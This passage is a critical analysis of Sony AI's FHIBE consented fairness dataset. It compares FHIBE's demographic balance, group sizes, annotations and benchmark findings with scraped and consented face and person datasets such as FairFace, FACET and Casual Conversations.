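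Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony AI aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but that crowdsourcing did not produce this balance. People aged 18 to 29 account for 55% of appearances and those aged 60 or over for 4%. Removing suspicious images added to the imbalance because it disproportionately affected older people, lighter-skinned people and those of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Type VI skin appears six times as often as type I. Sony AI's description of the dataset as "approximately balanced" on skin colour is generous, even with its caveat that lighter skin is under-represented. The opening of the datasheet also calls FHIBE "demographically balanced", which a later section contradicts.

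A fairness dataset doesn't have to match the world's population, however. Africa supplies under 3% of FACET and none of CCv1 or CCv2, so FHIBE's roughly 4,600 African images fill a gap. The imbalance matters when an auditor compares groups, because measuring how much worse a model does on older Africans than on older Europeans requires enough images of both.

It is hard to tell where the people in the three scraped face datasets come from. None of CelebA's 40 attributes concerns location, and UTKFace's labels cover only age, gender and race. Kärkkäinen and Joo used location when they built FairFace. They labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many images they took from each country. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from there, so FairFace's White faces probably come from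 different countries than many of its other faces. But the labels they describe are only race, gender and age, so a user can't tell whether a performance gap between races is partly due to differences between countries, such as in cameras and settings.

The scraped datasets clearly cover a wider range of ages than FHIBE. FHIBE includes people aged 18 to 75, while UTKFace also includes children and people over 75.

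### How small the groups become

An intersectional group is a set of people who share several attributes, such as women over 60 with very light skin. These groups matter because a model can do well on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall but badly on dark-skinned women. Xiang and colleagues present FHIBE's detailed labels as a major advantage for studying such groups. They get 1,234 groups when they divide the dataset by age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone.

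The median group has nine images, which may show only two people, since FHIBE contains between five and six appearances per person. The groups also overlap. Someone who gave "Africa" as their ancestry without a subregion counts in all five African subregions, so the 1,234 groups provide less separate evidence than 1,234 non-overlapping groups would.

What can nine images show? If a model fails on all nine, something is probably wrong and worth investigating. If it succeeds on all nine, that proves little, because a model that fails on 28% of such images would still have about a 5% chance of getting nine right in a row:

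$$(1-0.28)^9 \approx 0.05$$

This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but pictures of the same person are not, so the real uncertainty is greater. The problem is larger in face verification. With only 11 people of Oceanian ancestry in that test, FaceNet's score for them has a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.02 for people of African ancestry.

Xiang and colleagues considered only groups with at least ten people when they looked for those on which models did best and worst. This ruled out at least half of the 1,234 groups, which have nine images or fewer. The team also made its test for statistical significance stricter as the number of comparisons rose, to avoid mistaking chance for bias. With 100 groups there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a difference between two groups would be significant only if its p-value were below about 0.00001. Using finer groups therefore makes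 a real difference harder to confirm, because each group has fewer images and the test is stricter.

FHIBE's lead over Meta's datasets is less clear when the groups are based only on gender or pronoun, age and skin tone. On that basis, FHIBE has 92 groups and CCv2 has 137. The median group in FHIBE has 42 images, or about seven or eight people, which is not far from the median of 5 in CCv2. The figures for CCv1 and CCv2 are too low to add up to the number of videos, so they seem to be counts of people. FHIBE's distinctive contribution is ancestry, which neither of Meta's datasets includes.

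FairFace, by contrast, has seven races, two genders and nine age bands, which allow only 126 combinations and would average about 860 images each. That is enough to measure a difference of a few percentage points between many of the groups, as long as the crowdworkers labeled most of the faces correctly.

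## Pose, surroundings and what they reveal about bias

A performance gap between two groups doesn't show what causes it. A person detector might miss more older people because it handles ageing bodies badly, or because more of the older people in the test are sitting behind tables. An auditor needs information about the rest of the photograph to investigate this. Xiang told AIhub that FHIBE's users can examine hairstyles, poses and backgrounds for associations that contribute to a biased result.

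### What FHIBE records about each photograph

People in FHIBE reported their own pose, activity, age and ancestry. Whoever submitted the photograph described the setting. Annotators supplied the head pose, the camera distance and the pixel-level annotations. The last column of the table gives the two vendors' agreement in the 70-image check, where 1 is perfect. The boxes, keypoints and masks have their own measures of agreement, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

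| Label | Options | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose | 16, such as standing or swimming | Each person shown | 0.89 |
| Interaction with a person | 14, such as hugging | Each person shown | 0.90 |
| Interaction with an object | 33, such as brushing teeth | Each person shown | 0.75 |
| Scene | 10 outdoor types, 6 indoor | Submitter | 0.77 |
| Weather | 7 | Submitter | 0.80 |
| Lighting | 6 directions | Submitter | 0.62 |
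| Camera position | At, above or below eye level | Submitter | 0.86 |
| Head pose | Typical or atypical | Annotators | 0.71 |
| Camera distance | 5 bands | Annotators' face box | – |
| Face box | – | Annotators | 0.93 |
| Keypoints | 33, each visible or hidden | Annotators | 0.95 |
| Masks | 28 categories of body part and clothing | Annotators | 0.91 |

Hutiri and Hoag also list technical data from the image files, including camera model, shutter speed, aperture, ISO (sensitivity to light) and focal length.

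Some of these labels are crude. A head pose is labeled typical if the head turns less than 30 degrees sideways and tilts less than 30 degrees up or down. A face turned 35 degrees therefore gets the same label as a full profile, so an auditor can't measure how a model's accuracy falls as the head turns. The camera distance label is based on the height of the face in pixels, so a higher-resolution camera makes the same person seem closer.

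The lighting label records the direction of the light, not its brightness. Its agreement score of 0.62 is low partly because people could choose several directions. If one person chose "front" and another chose "front" and "above", their agreement would be only 0.5. The label is still noisy, and noise tends to hide real effects, which may partly explain why Xiang and colleagues found very small differences in model performance by lighting.

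### What the other datasets record

FairFace consists of cropped faces, and researchers commonly use cropped versions of UTKFace and CelebA too. Cropping removes the body and most of the setting. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) compares its own benchmark with earlier datasets and lists no lighting labels for UTKFace or FairFace. CelebA offers more, with five facial landmarks and 40 attributes. CelebAMask-HQ outlines 19 classes of facial parts and other regions, so it can be used to test face parsing, which means dividing a face into its parts.

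Xiang and colleagues criticize consented datasets for lacking pixel-level annotations, and CCv2 does lack them. Its videos also show only people's heads and shoulders, mostly indoors.

But Meta's datasets have some useful information that FHIBE lacks. Annotators labelled the activity in CCv2 second by second, and they marked the CCv1 videos recorded in low light. A FHIBE user would have to estimate the brightness from the shutter speed, aperture and ISO, so CCv1 is the more obvious choice for testing how well a face detector works on a video call in a dark room.

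Xiang and colleagues count 71 attributes and 8,571 attribute values in FHIBE, compared with 21 and 506 in CCv2. An attribute value is one possible answer, such as "type IV" for skin tone. The published list of labels yields fewer than 2,000 values, even counting every menu option, every age from 18 to 75, every month of capture and all 785 camera models. The rest are probably mostly camera settings, image dimensions and place names, with each distinct shutter speed or city counting as a value. These details are occasionally useful, but they don't make FHIBE 17 times as informative as CCv2. Sony AI says in *FHIBE Evaluation API*, the guide to its testing software, that FHIBE has "over thirty" attributes, so the count of 71 may include many technical fields as well.

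### How much pose matters

Xiang and colleagues compared the effects of different attributes by measuring the gap between the best and worst groups for each one:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{median score of the worst group}}{\text{median score of the best group}}$$

If a model's median score is 0.90 for people standing and 0.72 for people swimming, $D$ is 0.20. As with the intersectional groups, a comparison counted only if each group had at least ten people and the difference was statistically significant. Body pose and interactions with objects or other people had the largest gaps, averaged over all models and tasks.

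For Faster R-CNN, a model that detects people and objects, $D$ was 0.30 between people hugging and people photographed alone, 0.20 between swimming and standing, and 0.10 between skin types II and V. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of pose, because the measure compares only the most extreme pair of groups, and an attribute with 16 options is more likely to include an extreme pair than one with six.

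The pixel-level annotations suggest why some poses are difficult. The boxes around two people hugging had a median overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.03 for people handing something to each other, so a detector has more trouble separating them. Swimmers had a median of 18 visible keypoints, while people standing had 26.

Differences in framing can also look like national bias. Two models that outline people did better on photographs from Angola than on those from Morocco, with a $D$ of 0.11. But the Angolan photographs had more visible keypoints (a median of 30 against 25), and the people in them were closer to the camera and nearer the centre. Without the keypoint annotations, an auditor could easily have reported that the models work badly for Moroccans. Xiang and colleagues conclude that such differences between countries may have more to do with the photographs than with bias in the models.

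### Skin tone in person detection

Faster R-CNN has higher average recall for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but slightly higher average recall for people with lighter skin in FACET. To calculate average recall, the evaluator takes the area shared by the model's box around a person and the correct box, and divides it by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). The evaluator then calculates the share of people the model finds at each of ten minimum IoUs, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the ten results. A box with an IoU of 0.82 passes seven of the ten thresholds, so that person contributes 0.7.

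On FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues measured higher average recall for the darkest skin, type VI (0.92), than for the lightest, type I (0.88). On FACET, they found lower recall for the darkest skin tone (0.79) than for the lightest (0.81). Gustafson and colleagues had found a similar gap on FACET (72.6% against 75.5%). At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the model detected 96.5% of the darkest-skinned people and 98.4% of the lightest-skinned, and at 0.75 it detected 80.4% and 85.0%. The model therefore detects nearly everyone but draws less accurate boxes around people with darker skin.

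To investigate the FHIBE result, Xiang and colleagues used a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict the detector's score on each image from the annotations. The number of visible keypoints was a significant factor, and detection was better when more were visible. They looked only at images with many visible keypoints and found no significant difference between skin tones. They infer that most of the gap comes from people whose bodies are partly hidden.

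This finding leaves two possible explanations for the gap. Light-skinned people in FHIBE may be partly hidden more often, in which case the gap comes largely from the choice of photographs. Or the detector may perform worse on partly hidden people when their skin is light, which would be a real bias. Comparing skin tones among images with *few* visible keypoints would help separate these explanations. A non-significant result in a smaller set of images also doesn't prove that the gap is zero.

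The FHIBE analysis doesn't explain why the gap is reversed in FACET. The two datasets use different skin tone scales, and FACET's labels come from annotators rather than the people shown. Its photographs also differ in setting and composition. FACET has labels for lighting and for how much of a person is visible, so its images could be analyzed in a similar way.

### Age in face parsing

CelebAMask-HQ and FHIBE give different pictures of how age affects face parsing. The metric is the F1 score, which compares the area the model marks as, say, the nose with the correct area:

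$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared area}}{\text{model's area} + \text{correct area}}$$

Xiang and colleagues tested a model called DML CSR, averaging its score over all the categories of facial parts. It scored 0.84 on CelebAMask-HQ faces labelled "young" and 0.83 on the rest. On FHIBE, it scored 0.83 for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.79 for those aged 60 or over.

Xiang and colleagues then searched for labels that often accompanied low scores. They attributed much of the age gap to the model's poor performance on people with grey or white facial hair. A developer could respond by adding training photographs of people with grey beards, which is a more specific remedy than collecting more photographs of older people.

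CelebAMask-HQ probably showed such a small gap for reasons beyond its yes/no age label. DML CSR's developers trained the model on other images from the same dataset, so the test images resembled its training data. The celebrities in the dataset may also look younger than other people their age. CelebA has labels for grey hair, moustaches and goatees, so an auditor could have looked for a similar problem there, though less directly.

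Grey beards also can't explain a decline among people without facial hair. Comparing older and younger people in that group would show how much of the gap remains. FHIBE's masks have categories for face skin and head hair but none for beards. If the model and the annotators follow different rules for labelling beards, some of the apparent errors may reflect that difference.

### Hairstyles in face recognition

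ArcFace shows a gender gap in face verification on FHIBE but not on IMDB-WIKI. On FHIBE, it wrongly rejected 13% of same-person pairs for people who use she/her/hers and 2% for people who use he/him/his. On IMDB-WIKI, it wrongly rejected 34% for both women and men.

Xiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among FHIBE's women. A woman may wear her hair down in one photograph and up in another, and the model may mistake her for two different people because of the change. The researchers suggest that developers make their models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women, because collecting more could increase surveillance of groups that are already heavily scrutinised.

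The explanation is plausible, but women's photographs may also vary more in other ways, such as make-up. The hairstyle menu adds some uncertainty because it offers "up", "half-up" and "down" at each length, so long hair can change category in more ways than a shaved head. The two vendors' hairstyle labels had an agreement score of only 0.74, so some recorded changes of hairstyle may be labelling errors. A good test would compare women and men using only pairs of photographs in which the person's hairstyle stayed the same.

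ArcFace scored much lower on IMDB-WIKI for both sexes, which suggests that other difficulties, perhaps including faces labeled with the wrong name, may have hidden the effect of gender. The dataset's lack of hairstyle labels doesn't explain why it showed no gender gap.

Hair also affects face detection. RetinaFace, a face detector, scored 0.81 for people who use she/her/hers pronouns and 0.79 for those who use he/him/his, and a lack of visible hair contributed to the difference. Men without visible hair were often bald, while women without visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

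Xiang and colleagues describe their benchmarking analysis as "purely observational", and the same caution applies to all of these explanations, because nobody photographed the same people with and without beards or changed only their hairstyles.

### People as clues to the scene

FHIBE's scene labels and masks allow a more direct test, because an evaluator can hide the person and see what changes. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches an image, by having it choose between captions describing a person indoors and captions describing a person outdoors. Blacking out the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor photographs and less accurate on outdoor ones, which suggests that CLIP associates people with outdoor scenes. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry.

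CLIP also tended to classify photographs of people of African or Asian ancestry as rural. This is weaker evidence of bias, because FHIBE's scene labels don't divide places into rural and urban. Perhaps more of those photographs really were taken in the countryside.

### Easy photographs

FHIBE's photographs are easier for many models than those in scraped datasets. The subjects are usually close to the camera and near the middle of the frame. Sony AI's rules made this likely, since each image could show only one or two participants and at least 70% of each vendor's images had to show the main subject's whole body. FHIBE is therefore a poor test of how well a model works on images of crowds.

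In pose estimation, the three models placed 98% to 100% of keypoints correctly for every pronoun, skin tone and age group. Such scores leave little room for differences to appear, though a group at 98% still has twice the error rate of a group at 99%. The same models scored 97% to 100% on COCO, a scraped Microsoft dataset whose images the models' developers had used for pretraining, so FHIBE's photographs are not the only reason for the high scores. The metric is also lenient. It counts a keypoint as correct if it falls within half a head length of the right place, which for an adult is roughly 12 centimetres, enough to miss an elbow completely. Auditors could use FHIBE's keypoints with a stricter limit.

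Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which can be understood as the number of completely different images that would be as varied as the dataset. They used a neural network called SEER to convert each image into a list of numbers, then calculated the similarity of every pair. If $K$ is the table of similarities for $n$ images and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

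$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

A hundred identical photographs would score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common would score 100. The table gives scores for whole images, for images with the people blacked out, and for the people alone. MIAP is a set of labels for people in the scraped Open Images collection.

| Dataset | Whole image | Setting only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
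| MIAP | 151.2 | 74.4 | 53.9 |
| FACET | 93.5 | 62.7 | 27.5 |
| COCO | 86.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 |
| FHIBE | 69.6 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| CCv2 | 41.9 | – | – |
| CCv1 | 28.7 | – | – |

FHIBE is clearly more varied than Meta's consented datasets and less varied than the other three. Its people are about as varied as FACET's, but its settings score only half as high for variety. Framing may explain part of that difference, because blacking out a person who fills most of the picture leaves little background to compare.

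### Testing newer models

The experiments used FaceNet (2015), CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023), which were already old when FHIBE came out. The experiments demonstrate how to use the annotations, but the sizes of the gaps they found are a poor guide to how large the gaps are in 2026 vision models.

Sony AI provides free software for testing other models on nine tasks. It calculates scores for each group and reports the largest statistically significant gaps first. It can also analyse results from a model that ran elsewhere. According to the guide, a model with no significant gaps "is well balanced and exhibits low bias". That conclusion is too strong, because many of FHIBE's groups are so small that a serious gap could easily fail to reach significance.
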